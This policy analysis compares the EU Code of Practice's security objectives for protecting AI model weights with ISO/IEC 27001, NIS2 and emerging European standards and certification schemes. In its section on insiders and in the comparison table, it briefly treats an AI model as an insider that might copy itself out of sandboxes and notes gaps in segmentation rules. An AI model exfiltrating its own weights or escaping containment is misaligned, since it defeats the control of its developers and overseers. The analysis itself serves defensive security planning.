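One of the US developer's main uncertainties is whether it must already protect its unreleased second model. If it signed the Code, it would have to, because the Code covers development before release.

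The company's Security Goal for both models would have to cover at least the ten-person group and insiders. If the second model has dangerous capabilities, the company should also consider whether a state might want to steal it. The leased data centre needs particular attention, because the default method is to admit only people who need to be there and to inspect the site regularly. The company could write these measures into its contract with the landlord, or meet the same objective by protecting its own machines another way, perhaps with a locked and alarmed enclosure.

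The AI Office would first see an outline of these plans in the signatory's Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general terms how the company manages risk. Signatories must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approval. The full account of the model's security comes in the Model Report, normally due by the time of release. The company should start work before then, because the European Commission's third draft says some security measures can take up to a year to put in place.

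The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would go in the current model's report, to help explain how the protections on the customer-facing servers align with international standards. It would add little to the second model's report.

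## ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2 measured against the Code's security list, since August 2025

Since the AI Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025, signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have had to relate their existing security work to the 25 objectives in its Appendix 4. ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2 have close equivalents for about a third of these objectives, mostly those on ordinary network and building security. They are much weaker on protections specific to model weights and on testing whether those protections would stop a capable thief.

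### How ISO/IEC 27001 certification works

ISO/IEC 27001 requires every certified organisation to have a management system, meaning routines for deciding what security it needs, putting it in place and checking that it works. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, such as "physical entry" and "use of cryptography", and the organisation has some choice over which to apply. Of the 93 controls, 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological.

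Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company starts by setting the scope, which can be the whole business or a single service. It then assesses the risks within that scope, using its own method and its own threshold for acceptable risk. For the risks it wants to reduce, it chooses controls and compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked anything.

The company records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the chosen controls, gives the reasons for them, and explains why the company left out any of the 93. BSI, the British standards body, describes Annex A as crucial for showing that a company has carried out this step.

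A company can also add its own controls. An AI developer could write "keep a register of every copy of the weights" into its Statement of Applicability, and the auditor would check it like any other control.

The auditor works for a certification body, which a national accreditation body supervises. In the first audit, the auditor reads the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Auditors work from samples. To check the control on access rights, an auditor might pick ten people who left in the past year and ask when the company closed their accounts. The auditor returns at least once a year for a smaller audit. The certificate lasts three years, and the company needs another full audit before it expires.

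Certification auditors check that a company has a sensible security process and follows it. They don't normally try to break in. The audit result is worth knowing, but a company that passes can still be breached by a skilled attacker. The certificate gives little more than the company's name, the scope and the dates, so anyone relying on it should also ask for the Statement of Applicability and the audit report.

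### Comparing the lists

NIS2's ten headings are too general to compare with the Code line by line, but the annex to the European Commission's implementing regulation is detailed enough. According to Recital 3 of the regulation, the annex is based on standards that include ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002, which gives advice on each control. The annex and ISO/IEC 27001 are therefore similar by design, so a company's success on both is weaker evidence than success on two independent lists would be.

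ENISA has mapped the annex to ISO/IEC 27001. ENISA's *Implementing Guidance* (2024), a consultation draft, listed the related ISO controls after each group of requirements. ENISA published the final guidance on 26 June 2025, two weeks before the Code. The mapping is now a separate spreadsheet, in version 1.2 (ENISA, 2025).

Moulinos and Theocharidou (2025) warn in the final version of *Technical Implementation Guidance* that the mapping is not a measure of equivalence, because it points to related requirements without assessing whether they fully cover the regulation. For example, the draft matches the regulation's rule on malicious and unauthorised software with two ISO controls, one on malware and one on intellectual property rights. The second is relevant because unauthorised software is often unlicensed, but a company could license every program it runs and still have no defence against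 malware.

ENISA's guidance doesn't deal with the Code, so the verdicts in the table below are not ENISA's. They come from reading the three texts side by side:

- **Full** means that a company doing what ISO/IEC 27001 or the regulation describes would normally meet the Code's objective.
- **Partial** means that the subject is the same, but a company could satisfy the other text and still fall short of the Code.
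- **Absent** means that neither text has a rule aimed at the problem.

All the verdicts assume that the company applies the ISO control and that its certificate covers the machines holding the weights.

| Objective in Appendix 4 of the Code, with its default method | Nearest ISO/IEC 27001 control | Nearest point in the NIS2 regulation's annex | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(1) Keep intruders off the network: multi-factor login, separate guest network | 5.15 Access control; 8.5 Secure authentication; 8.20 Networks security | 6.7, 11.6, 11.7 | Full |
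| 4.1(2) Reduce social engineering: email filters | 6.3 Awareness, education and training; 8.7 Protection against malware | 6.7.2(k), 8.1 | Partial |
| 4.1(3) Reduce risks from portable devices: rules on removable media | 7.10 Storage media | 12.3 | Full |
| 4.1(4) Reduce risks from software flaws: regular updates | 8.8 Management of technical vulnerabilities | 6.6, 6.10 | Full |
| 4.2(1) Account for every copy of the weights: secure registry | 5.9 Inventory of information and other associated assets | 12.4 | Partial |
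| 4.2(2) Stop copying to unmanaged devices: access management and alerts | 8.3 Information access restriction; 8.12 Data leakage prevention | 3.2, 11.2 | Partial |
| 4.2(3) Protect weights in storage and transit: 256-bit encryption, keys on a Trusted Platform Module | 8.24 Use of cryptography | 9.2 | Partial |
| 4.2(4) Protect weights in temporary storage: decrypt only into memory that doesn't retain data | 8.24 Use of cryptography | 9.2 | Partial |
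| 4.2(5) Protect weights in use: confidential computing | 8.24 Use of cryptography | 9.2 | Absent |
| 4.2(6) Keep intruders away from the machines: restricted entry, inspections | 7.2 Physical entry; 7.4 Physical security monitoring | 13.3 | Full |
| 4.3(1) Prevent unnecessary access to weights: explicit authorisation, checks every six months | 5.18 Access rights; 8.3 Information access restriction | 11.2, 11.7 | Full |
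| 4.3(2) Find flaws in software that can reach the weights: thorough review | 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance | 6.2, 6.5 | Partial |
| 4.3(3) Stop weights leaving through interfaces: output rate limits | 8.12 Data leakage prevention | 6.7.2(c) | Partial |
| 4.3(4) Reduce risks from insiders and hijacked accounts: few people with unhardened access | 8.2 Privileged access rights | 11.2, 11.3 | Partial |
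| 4.4(1) Keep out people who seek a job in order to steal: background checks | 6.1 Screening | 10.2 | Full |
| 4.4(2) Make staff aware of insider threats: training | 6.3 Awareness, education and training | 8.1, 8.2 | Partial |
| 4.4(3) Stop a model copying itself out: sandboxes | 8.22 Segregation of networks | 6.8 | Absent |
| 4.4(4) Reduce sabotage of training and use: checks for tampering with data | 8.24 Use of cryptography | 9.1 | Partial |
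| 4.5(1) Get outside validation if in-house expertise is inadequate: external reviews | 5.35 Independent review of information security | 2.3 | Partial |
| 4.5(2) Find gaps in network and physical security: frequent red-teaming | 8.29 Security testing in development and acceptance | 6.5 | Partial |
| 4.5(3) Check public-facing software: rewards for people who report flaws | 8.8 Management of technical vulnerabilities | 6.5, 6.10 | Partial |
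| 4.5(4) Check protections against insiders: personnel integrity tests | 6.1 Screening | 10.2 | Absent |
| 4.5(5) Let outsiders report problems: secure channels | 6.8 Information security event reporting | 3.3, 6.10.2(e) | Partial |
| 4.5(6) Detect suspicious activity: detection tools on all networks and devices | 8.16 Monitoring activities | 3.2, 6.9 | Full |
| 4.5(7) Respond to attacks: a security team | 5.24 Incident management planning; 5.26 Response to incidents | 3.5 | Full |

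Eight measures match fully, 14 match partially and three have no match. Three of the four general measures in Appendix 4.1 match fully. Of the six measures that protect the weights, only control of physical access matches fully.

Some of the partial verdicts are close calls. Least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their work needs, seems to cover 4.3(4), but it doesn't necessarily keep the number of people with access to the weights low, as the Code calls for. If 200 researchers each have a good reason to open the weights, a company can apply the principle properly and still have 200 people who could steal them.

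Even where the texts fully match, companies may still have work to do. The Code's default method for network access includes 802.1X, a protocol that checks a device before letting it connect. Neither of the other texts requires this protocol. Under the Code, companies must also check at least every six months who can reach the weights, while the regulation only requires reviews "at planned intervals".

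### Protecting the weights

Any company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate probably has an inventory of its assets, which is a good start on the Code's **registry of weights**. But the inventory may not be detailed enough, because the regulation lets a company choose a level of detail that suits its needs. Recital 26 suggests recording each asset's location and owner, but a company could comply with one entry for "model weights" and another for the servers. The Code's registry has to list every device and location where weights are stored, including the copy a researcher made last week for an experiment, so a spreadsheet updated once a quarter isn't enough.

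On **encryption**, the ISO control lets the company choose the strength. The regulation requires a policy on the type and strength of encryption for each class of asset. Moulinos and Theocharidou refer companies to other documents for key lengths, including German government recommendations, and set no minimum. A company could therefore satisfy all three with 128-bit keys, which are still widely considered secure, but the Code's default is at least 256-bit security.

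The guidance doesn't mention Trusted Platform Modules either, although it advises companies to protect the equipment that stores their keys. Many large companies keep keys in hardware security modules, dedicated devices that serve many machines. This seems at least as good as a chip in each server, so a signatory could offer it as an alternative.

Encrypting stored and transmitted weights doesn't fully protect them, because a processor normally has to decrypt them before using them. A dishonest administrator who controls the machine could then read them from its memory. **Confidential computing** removes much of this risk by running the model in a protected part of the hardware, which keeps its memory encrypted and can prove to other machines what software it is running. The regulation names "data at rest and data in transit" but not data in use, and ENISA's chapter on cryptography doesn't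 cover data in use either. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a company might reasonably phase it in.

**Output rate limits** cap how much data can leave a server in a given time. They suit model weights well because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a cap of one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than 11 days, and the security team would have a decent chance of noticing.

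The ISO control on data leakage has the same aim and might lead a company to set such a cap. The regulation requires companies to block network traffic they don't need and, where appropriate, to log traffic in both directions. Neither measure limits how much data passes over a connection the company needs, and logs alone would only help investigators reconstruct the 13-minute theft afterwards.

### Insiders, including models

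The insider measures in ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2 are meant for people, while the Code also treats models as insiders. The Code's default method for stopping a model from copying itself out is a **sandbox**, an isolated environment in which a model can run code without reaching anything else.

The nearest equivalent is network segmentation. The regulation requires companies to divide their networks into zones and to separate the systems that serve customers from those used for development and testing. That helps, but an AI agent working in the development zone may share that zone with the weights. The regulation's access rules apply to software as well as people, so a careful company would restrict what the agent can open. However, the regulation does not require the company to assume that the agent may be trying to escape.

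Checking training data for tampering is a partial match, for a similar reason. ENISA's guidance recommends cryptographic checks that detect unauthorised changes to important stored data. These would detect an employee's changes to a data set after the company collected it, but not text that an attacker planted on a website before the company downloaded it, because the stored copy wouldn't have changed since the download.

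The Code doesn't define **personnel integrity testing**. Presumably it means staging a temptation, such as having someone pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for a file, to see whether the engineer reports it. ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2 rely on background checks, which mostly cover what people did before they were hired. Employment and privacy laws may restrict integrity tests in some countries, so some signatories will probably propose an alternative.

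### Testing the defences

In **red-teaming**, specialists attack a company's systems as a real intruder would. The Code's default is frequent red-teaming, as appropriate to the systemic risks. The NIS2 regulation requires a company to have a policy on security testing, but the company decides which tests it needs and how often to run them.

ENISA's final guidance includes red-teaming and bug bounty programmes (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) in a list of tests to consider. The equivalent list in the 2024 draft had neither. But companies need only pick the most suitable test or tests, so a company that runs automated vulnerability scans and reviews its code could fairly say it has followed the advice.

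The three texts are closer on independent reviews. The regulation lets a company's own staff carry them out if they are outside the line of authority of the people under review, and the ISO control is similarly flexible. The Code requires outside reviewers only if the company lacks the expertise. The texts differ more in what the reviewers examine. A review under the regulation covers the company's approach to security and how the company implements it. A review under the Code has to establish whether the protections meet the Security Goal, so somebody has to consider how a particular kind of attacker would try to steal the weights.

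### Where NIS2 asks for more

The NIS2 regulation is stricter than the Code in some areas. The Code requires policies on removable media, whereas the regulation requires companies to block such devices technically unless there is an organisational reason to use them. The regulation also covers logs and people who change jobs or leave in much more detail.

The regulation's section on suppliers has no real counterpart in Appendix 4. Where appropriate, contracts must give the company a right to audit the supplier or receive audit reports, require the supplier to report incidents without undue delay, and set rules on background checks for the supplier's staff. Whether or not NIS2 applies to it, an AI developer that rents space in a data centre needs these terms to meet the Code's objective on physical access, and it can copy them from the regulation.

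The two sets of rules conflict over backups. The regulation requires companies to keep backup copies of data in a safe place, far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site. This is sensible for most data, but every backup of model weights is another complete copy that someone could steal. The conflict is manageable because the regulation bases backup plans on a risk assessment and requires access controls on the copies. A company could keep one encrypted backup, enter it in the registry and guard it as carefully as the original. But the people who plan for disasters need to coordinate with those who protect the weights, and in many companies they are in different teams.

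All three texts also let companies depart from their lists and make them write down why. The reasons go in the Statement of Applicability for ISO/IEC 27001, in a documented explanation for NIS2 and in the Model Report for the Code. A company could keep all of these reasons in one internal register of exceptions, but the Code is the strictest of the three, because a signatory that drops one of its methods has to replace it. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company leave out a control that its risk assessment doesn't call for, and the regulation lets it skip some requirements that it considers inappropriate or unfeasible.

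### How strong the attacker is

The table compares types of protection, but it can't show how strong each one has to be. For example, two companies could both get a tick for "physical entry" because they have a lock on the door, even if only one of the locks would delay a professional burglar.

The Code requires every Security Goal to cover at least insiders and the ten-person group. ISO/IEC 27001 has no such minimum, so a company decides for itself which attackers are likely and how much risk to accept. It could conclude that such a group probably won't target it, have a manager sign off on the remaining risk, and keep its certificate.

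Under the NIS2 regulation, companies must likewise set their risk tolerance according to their "risk appetite" and weigh the cost of a measure against its expected benefit. Management can accept whatever risk is left.

ISO/IEC 27001 does, however, require organisations to identify the legal and contractual requirements that affect their security, and one of its 93 controls is specifically about this. A company that has signed the Code should therefore treat the Code's Security Goal as a requirement and build its risk assessment around it. The ISO process would then cover the ten-person group, and the auditor could ask what the company has done about that group.

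This is probably the best way to combine the two. It makes the certificate more relevant, but the auditor would check that the company had identified the requirement and planned for it, and would usually have neither the time nor the skills to judge whether the plan would keep such a group out. A reader also can't tell from the certificate that the company took this approach.

### Whose losses count

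A company assessing risks for ISO/IEC 27001 usually considers how an incident would harm the company itself. It can also consider harm to other people, and sometimes it has to because the law protects them, as with personal data. But a company can be certified even if it considers only its own losses, legal penalties and reputation. The Code starts from the systemic risks of a stolen model, which fall mostly on the public.

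Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals its model, and that a theft would cost it €200 million in lost business. The expected loss is €2 million a year, so a new security measure that would prevent the theft for €4 million a year looks like a waste of money.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a thief would use the model to cause €50 billion of damage to other people. That adds an expected loss of €5 million a year (1% of 1% of €50 billion), for a total of €7 million. The same measure is then well worth buying. Few companies calculate risks this precisely, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But a company that rates risks as "high", "medium" or "low" faces the same problem, because the theft of a dangerous model may be a medium risk for its owner and a high one for everyone else.

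NIS2 falls between ISO/IEC 27001 and the Code, because under NIS2 companies must consider how an incident would affect society. A developer that takes this seriously should include the harm a thief could do with its model. Its NIS2 risk assessment may then be more useful to the AI Office than the one behind its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, even though NIS2 and ISO/IEC 27001 list very similar controls.

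### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and what providers hold

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, helps with this problem. It requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It also has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can run both as one system, with shared internal audits and management reviews.

The useful way to combine ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001 is to feed the results of the AI impact assessment into the security risk assessment. If the impact assessment finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the risk assessment should rate the theft of the model's weights as correspondingly severe. Holding both certificates doesn't prove that a company has made this connection. Like ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company must be able to withstand,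 so adding it doesn't raise the level of protection required.

Unlike both, SOC 2 is an American audit report, not a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria, of which only the security criteria are compulsory. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a "Type 2" report covers how well they worked over several months. A Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and any failures, so the AI Office could learn more from it than from an ISO certificate. But the company chooses which system the report covers and describes its own controls, so the report has the same weakness on scope.

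Large AI developers hold such credentials. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. OpenAI has SOC 2 reports that cover its programming interface and the business versions of ChatGPT. Microsoft and Google have ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for their cloud services, which may help show that the buildings and servers a model runs on are secure. Companies get most of these credentials, and choose their scopes, to reassure customers about their data.

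Published safety frameworks tend to use standards as guidance rather than offer a certificate as proof that the model weights are safe. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, for example, named ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 among the sources that its security measures should follow where appropriate. Outsiders can't easily see whether providers offer certificates as proof in their Model Reports, because the AI Office handles those reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

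METR (2025), a US research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the Code. The template has one heading for security mitigations and another for their effectiveness. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could support a fair amount of what a company writes under the first heading, but would help much less with the second.

### What the example company should do

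The US developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and supporting documents are decent evidence that the copy of the current model on the customer-facing servers meets the eight objectives with full matches, if the Statement of Applicability includes the relevant controls. They are also a starting point for the 14 objectives with partial matches. For the leased building, the auditor may have relied on the landlord's certificate, so the company should check before it tells the AI Office that anyone has inspected the building's physical security.

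The company could extend the certificate's scope to the research machines, the backups and the unreleased model, which would mean assessing the risks there, choosing controls and letting the auditor take samples. To do this well, the company should start the risk assessment from its Security Goal, include harm to the public, and add the Code's missing measures to the Statement of Applicability as its own controls. The auditor would then check each year that the registry of weights is up to date and that someone still reviews access every six months, since such practices tend to lapse when nobody checks them.

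An outside security review would instead test whether someone could actually steal the weights. The company could place a harmless dummy file next to the real weights and ask the reviewers to get it out, once from the internet and once from an ordinary employee's account. If they succeeded, the company would know what to fix, but a failed attempt would offer only limited reassurance, because a review lasting a few weeks is a far smaller effort than the one in the Security Goal. Starting the reviewers inside the network partly makes up for this, since it saves them the time a real attacker would spend getting in.

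The company would put the reviewers' report in its Model Report, where the AI Office could read it alongside the company's own account. If the company can afford only the review or an extended certificate before it releases the second model, it should choose the review, which is more likely to find the weakness a thief would use. An extended certificate would mostly confirm that the company runs its security in an orderly way, which the AI Office may already accept.

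## European standards and certification schemes that could give legal recognition, 2025 to 2026

Outside reviews and ISO/IEC 27001 audits can only serve as evidence that a provider protects its model well enough, whereas a provider that met a harmonised standard would have a presumption of conformity. By December 2026 the AI Act had one harmonised standard, on quality management, and a draft standard on cybersecurity, both for high-risk AI systems. The Commission has not asked for a standard on protecting systemic-risk models.

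### From a request to a legal presumption

The European Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies for a standard and specifying which legal requirements it should cover. For the AI Act, the request went to CEN and to CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical engineering. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft then goes out for public comment, known as an enquiry, and normally on to a formal vote. The Commission says its officials attend meetings as observers and can point out problems early, but don't write the text.

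Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company can see which requirements the presumption covers. An authority can still try to prove that a manufacturer does not comply, so the Commission slightly overstated the effect when it wrote, in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, that manufacturers relying on such a standard are "automatically deemed compliant".

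The first standard to complete the whole process was EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard's reference was published in the Official Journal on 14 October. Until then, a company that fully followed the standard got no presumption of conformity from it.

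The work has fallen behind schedule. The original request dates from May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation to the Council of the European Union. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

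These delays were one reason legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Providers of systemic-risk models got no extension and have had to protect their models since August 2025 with no standard to follow.

### Should the Commission ask for a standard on models?

The Commission's request for standards covers ten areas, including cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission has put those off while it tests the Code.

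There is a decent case for waiting. The first reference in the Official Journal came 41 months after the first request. At that pace, a request for a model security standard in January 2027 would lead to a presumption of conformity in June 2030. A second attempt might well be faster, because the Commission made its first request before the AI Act was final. But even half that time is long for a standard on keeping out attackers whose tools improve every few months.

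A weak standard could also leave the public worse off than no standard. A provider that met it would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove that the protection was inadequate, whereas at present the provider has to show that it is adequate. Under Article 55(2), providers can rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard exists, so a standard might also displace the Code's Security Goal, which at least sets a minimum for the attackers that providers must protect against.

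Waiting mainly hurts smaller providers. A very large company can afford lawyers and security specialists to explain an unusual set-up to the AI Office, but a company with a few hundred staff would benefit more from a document that sets out which security measures are enough.

### The AI security standards at the end of 2026

Several documents have titles or numbers that suggest they might fill the gap. None of them creates a presumption for the model security duty.

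| Document | What it covers | Status | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management by providers of AI systems | Reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 | Presumption for high-risk systems |
| prEN 18282 | AI-specific attacks on high-risk systems | Draft; public enquiry ended in July 2026 | None yet; later, a possible presumption for high-risk systems |
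| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI models and systems | Published European standard | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on attacks against AI systems | Draft international standard in May 2026 | None |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security management in any organisation | Published; CEN and CENELEC have also adopted it as a European standard | None |

The letters "EN" mean only that a European standards body has adopted the text, so an EN version of ISO/IEC 27001 has no special legal force under the AI Act.

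The most relevant draft standard is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Its public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, with a formal vote to follow (CEN, *prEN 18282*, 2026). The standard is meant to support Article 15(5), the AI Act's security requirement for high-risk systems (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Providers of other AI systems can use it too, but the presumption of conformity would not extend to Article 55, which contains the security duty for the most capable models.

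The draft covers only attacks that exploit the way AI works, and leaves conventional security, such as protecting servers and networks, to other standards. It sets out measures against tampering with training data, tampering with ready-made components used in training, inputs that trick the model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For tampering with training data, for example, it has separate headings on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving the attack, and on limiting its effects.

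That division matters a great deal for model weights, because the draft doesn't cover someone breaking into a server and copying them. Although the draft's definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting a model's parameters, the accompanying notes describe attacks through a system's outputs and interfaces. For example, an attacker might send a model a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers.

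The draft also defines the security of AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties". That description doesn't easily cover an employee who leaks the weights or a model that copies itself out, both of which the Code counts as insider threats.

A provider could still use prEN 18282 for the Code's objective on sabotage of training, which ISO/IEC 27001 and NIS2 only partly cover. The draft has one section on preventing and detecting tampering with training data and another on testing for it. Applying both prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27001 would cover more of the Code than applying either alone, but the provider would need its own rules for tracking copies of the weights and protecting them in use.

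ETSI EN 304 223 comes from ETSI, the third European standards body, which works mainly on telecommunications. The standard is based on a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles apply from design to disposal and include protecting infrastructure and tracking assets. Unlike prEN 18282, it expressly covers models as well as systems. Its last principle, on disposing of data and models properly, is useful to Code signatories, whose security commitment for a retired model lasts until they have securely deleted its weights.

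EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission addressed its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, which produced the standard. It is also a baseline for ordinary organisations, so a company could meet it without considering whether ten skilled attackers with a million euros could access a model's weights.

ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on security threats to AI systems. It contains advice rather than requirements, so auditors cannot certify against it. CEN-CENELEC cited it as a draft in May 2026 and took the definition of data poisoning from it. The parts that prEN 18282 borrows may therefore reach European law indirectly.

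### Risks to organisations or to people?

Adopting international standards would be the quickest way to get European ones. CEN can adopt an ISO text in full, and the Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the AI Act, but there is disagreement over how often they fit.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, set out what it expects of the new standards in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It criticises existing ISO and IEC standards because they mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself and its own objectives, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Office takes a similar position in its slides on the Act and cybersecurity, where the principle is "international first", but only as long as the international standards cover the same type of risks as the Act.

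prEN 18282 does not entirely avoid the problem. Its introduction refers to harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, but a note to its definition of cybersecurity risk, taken from the ISO/IEC 27000 series, describes threats that "cause harm to an organization".

Those who favour international standards reply that a company selling in many countries shouldn't have to run a separate security programme for Europe, and that security experts worldwide have already tested the standards' methods in practice. The industry paper in the German lobby register that called for the Code's drafters to defer to standards such as ISO 27001 made much the same case. Supporters can also point out that ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't stop a company from counting harm to the public when it assesses its risks.

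For model security, the Joint Research Centre is right about how much protection a company needs, and the other side is right about most of the methods. Encryption works the same way whoever would suffer from a theft, but a company that ignores everyone else's losses will decide to spend a different amount on it. A sensible European standard could adopt the ISO controls and add rules on whose losses count and which attackers to plan for. The Commission made a comparable choice on quality management when it judged that ISO/IEC 42001 had the wrong goals and asked for EN 18286 instead.

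### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act provides a separate route to recognition by allowing the Commission to adopt certification schemes, usually prepared by ENISA, that are valid in every member state. A certificate under one of these schemes can create a presumption of conformity with another EU law, but only if that law provides for it. The AI Act does so for the security of high-risk systems but not for models.

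The Cybersecurity Act has three assurance levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". The high level covers protection against state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and evaluators must test that protection by trying to break in. This level is much closer to the Code's Security Goal than an ISO/IEC 27001 audit is. No scheme exists for protecting model weights at the high level, but one could in principle provide the independent testing that ISO certificates lack.

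The first scheme, EUCC, certifies hardware and software products and has applied since February 2025. It uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of products such as chips and smart cards. A provider couldn't use it to certify its weights or data centre, but it could buy certified components. The Code's default method is to keep encryption keys on a special chip, and a certificate for that chip is good evidence that the keys are hard to extract. The certificate doesn't show that the company encrypts every copy of the weights or carefully controls who can use the keys.

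EUCS, the planned scheme for cloud services, would be more relevant, because a cloud provider's certificate could cover the buildings and servers where a model runs. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. Governments then argued over whether to reserve the highest level for providers beyond the reach of foreign law, which would have shut out American companies. Supporters wanted to stop foreign governments from demanding European data. Opponents thought the restriction was more about protecting European cloud companies than about security.

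Even a finished EUCS would cover a cloud service, and a developer's research machines may not be part of one.

### The January 2026 proposals

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act and amend NIS2. Certification schemes can currently cover products, services and processes. The new act would also let a company certify its "cyber posture", meaning its security as an organisation. The Commission wants ENISA to prepare new schemes within 12 months by default, presumably because of the history of EUCS.

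Under the NIS2 proposal, companies could use such a certificate to show that they meet the directive's security requirements. That would be a change, since an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has no defined legal effect under NIS2.

The new certificate would cover a whole organisation, so its scope should be harder to narrow than that of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, although that depends on the scheme's rules and on which legal entity applies for it. For example, an Irish subsidiary might get its own security posture certified without anyone examining its American parent's training cluster.

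Such a certificate would not create a presumption of conformity under Article 55 of the AI Act, and because it would cover an organisation, it would be an awkward fit even for the Act's rule on high-risk systems. A provider could offer it to the AI Office as evidence of "alternative adequate means". It would probably be better evidence than an ordinary ISO certificate, because the scheme would be written with NIS2 in mind, and NIS2 requires companies to consider harm to society. But a scheme for hospitals, water companies and cloud providers is unlikely to cover model weights in much detail.

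No company can get one of these certificates yet. The European Parliament and the Council first have to approve both proposals. Then someone has to write a scheme, and auditors have to qualify under it. Member states would have a year to put the NIS2 changes into national law, and Ireland has not yet passed its law on the original directive.

### What the 2026 amendment of the AI Act changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 55, so a provider has the same duty to protect its model and the same ways to show that it complies. But some changes to the surrounding provisions affect how much recognition a provider can hope for.

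The most important one concerns codes of practice. The Commission used to have the power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The amendment removed that power. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Recital 41 explains that formal approval isn't strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Signatories had little reason to think otherwise, but the point is now in the recitals of a law. (The same recital says that providers can rely on codes under Article 54(2), which is about companies' representatives in the EU. It almost certainly means Article 55(2).)

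The new paragraph on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) repeats a rule that the CRA already contained. According to recital 19, the legislators repeated it to make it more visible and did not intend to change how the two laws interact.

The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and certain product laws together. This requirement, too, is limited to high-risk systems. The product laws are those listed in Annex I of the AI Act, which cover products such as toys and medical devices. The list does not include NIS2 or the CRA.

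Bodies that want to assess high-risk AI systems must use a new list of codes to specify which technologies they are qualified to examine. The list includes a code for generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, but none for the models themselves, because the Act has no conformity assessment for them.

Legislators did extend recognition from one law to another for machinery. Until the EU's machinery law has its own AI standards, a high-risk system that meets the AI Act's harmonised standards will also benefit from a presumption of conformity under the machinery law. They could have added a similar clause to let NIS2 certificates count towards Article 55, or at least the parts of it that concern buildings and networks, but they did not. Recital 4 does call on authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations in supervision, and a provider could cite it when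 asking the AI Office to accept work already done for a NIS2 supervisor.

The amendment gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot app. The office can now inspect business premises in the EU when it supervises such a system. It may use what it learns only for the purposes of the AI Act, but that act includes the duty to protect the model. While inspecting a company over an app, the office could therefore also raise questions about how the company protects the underlying model's weights.

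### The Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July, the day before the Omnibus was signed. The plan is a policy document that creates no legal duties. In its press release, the European Commission (2026) described the existing laws as fit to deal with cybersecurity in the age of AI, and the plan mostly aims to put them into practice.

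The plan mainly concerns what attackers and defenders can do with powerful models. When it discusses providers' duties, it cites Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risks, but not point (d), on protecting the model itself. This omission is odd in a plan about AI-powered attacks, since a thief could use a stolen model for hacking.

Three of the plan's actions could still affect providers. One is a European centre of expertise for evaluating models, which the Commission plans to support in 2027. The centre will examine what models can do and how well providers' precautions work. The plan specifies that it will not be a conformity assessment body, so a good report from it will not create a presumption of conformity. But if the evaluators find that a model is very good at hacking, the provider will find it harder to defend a modest Security Goal.

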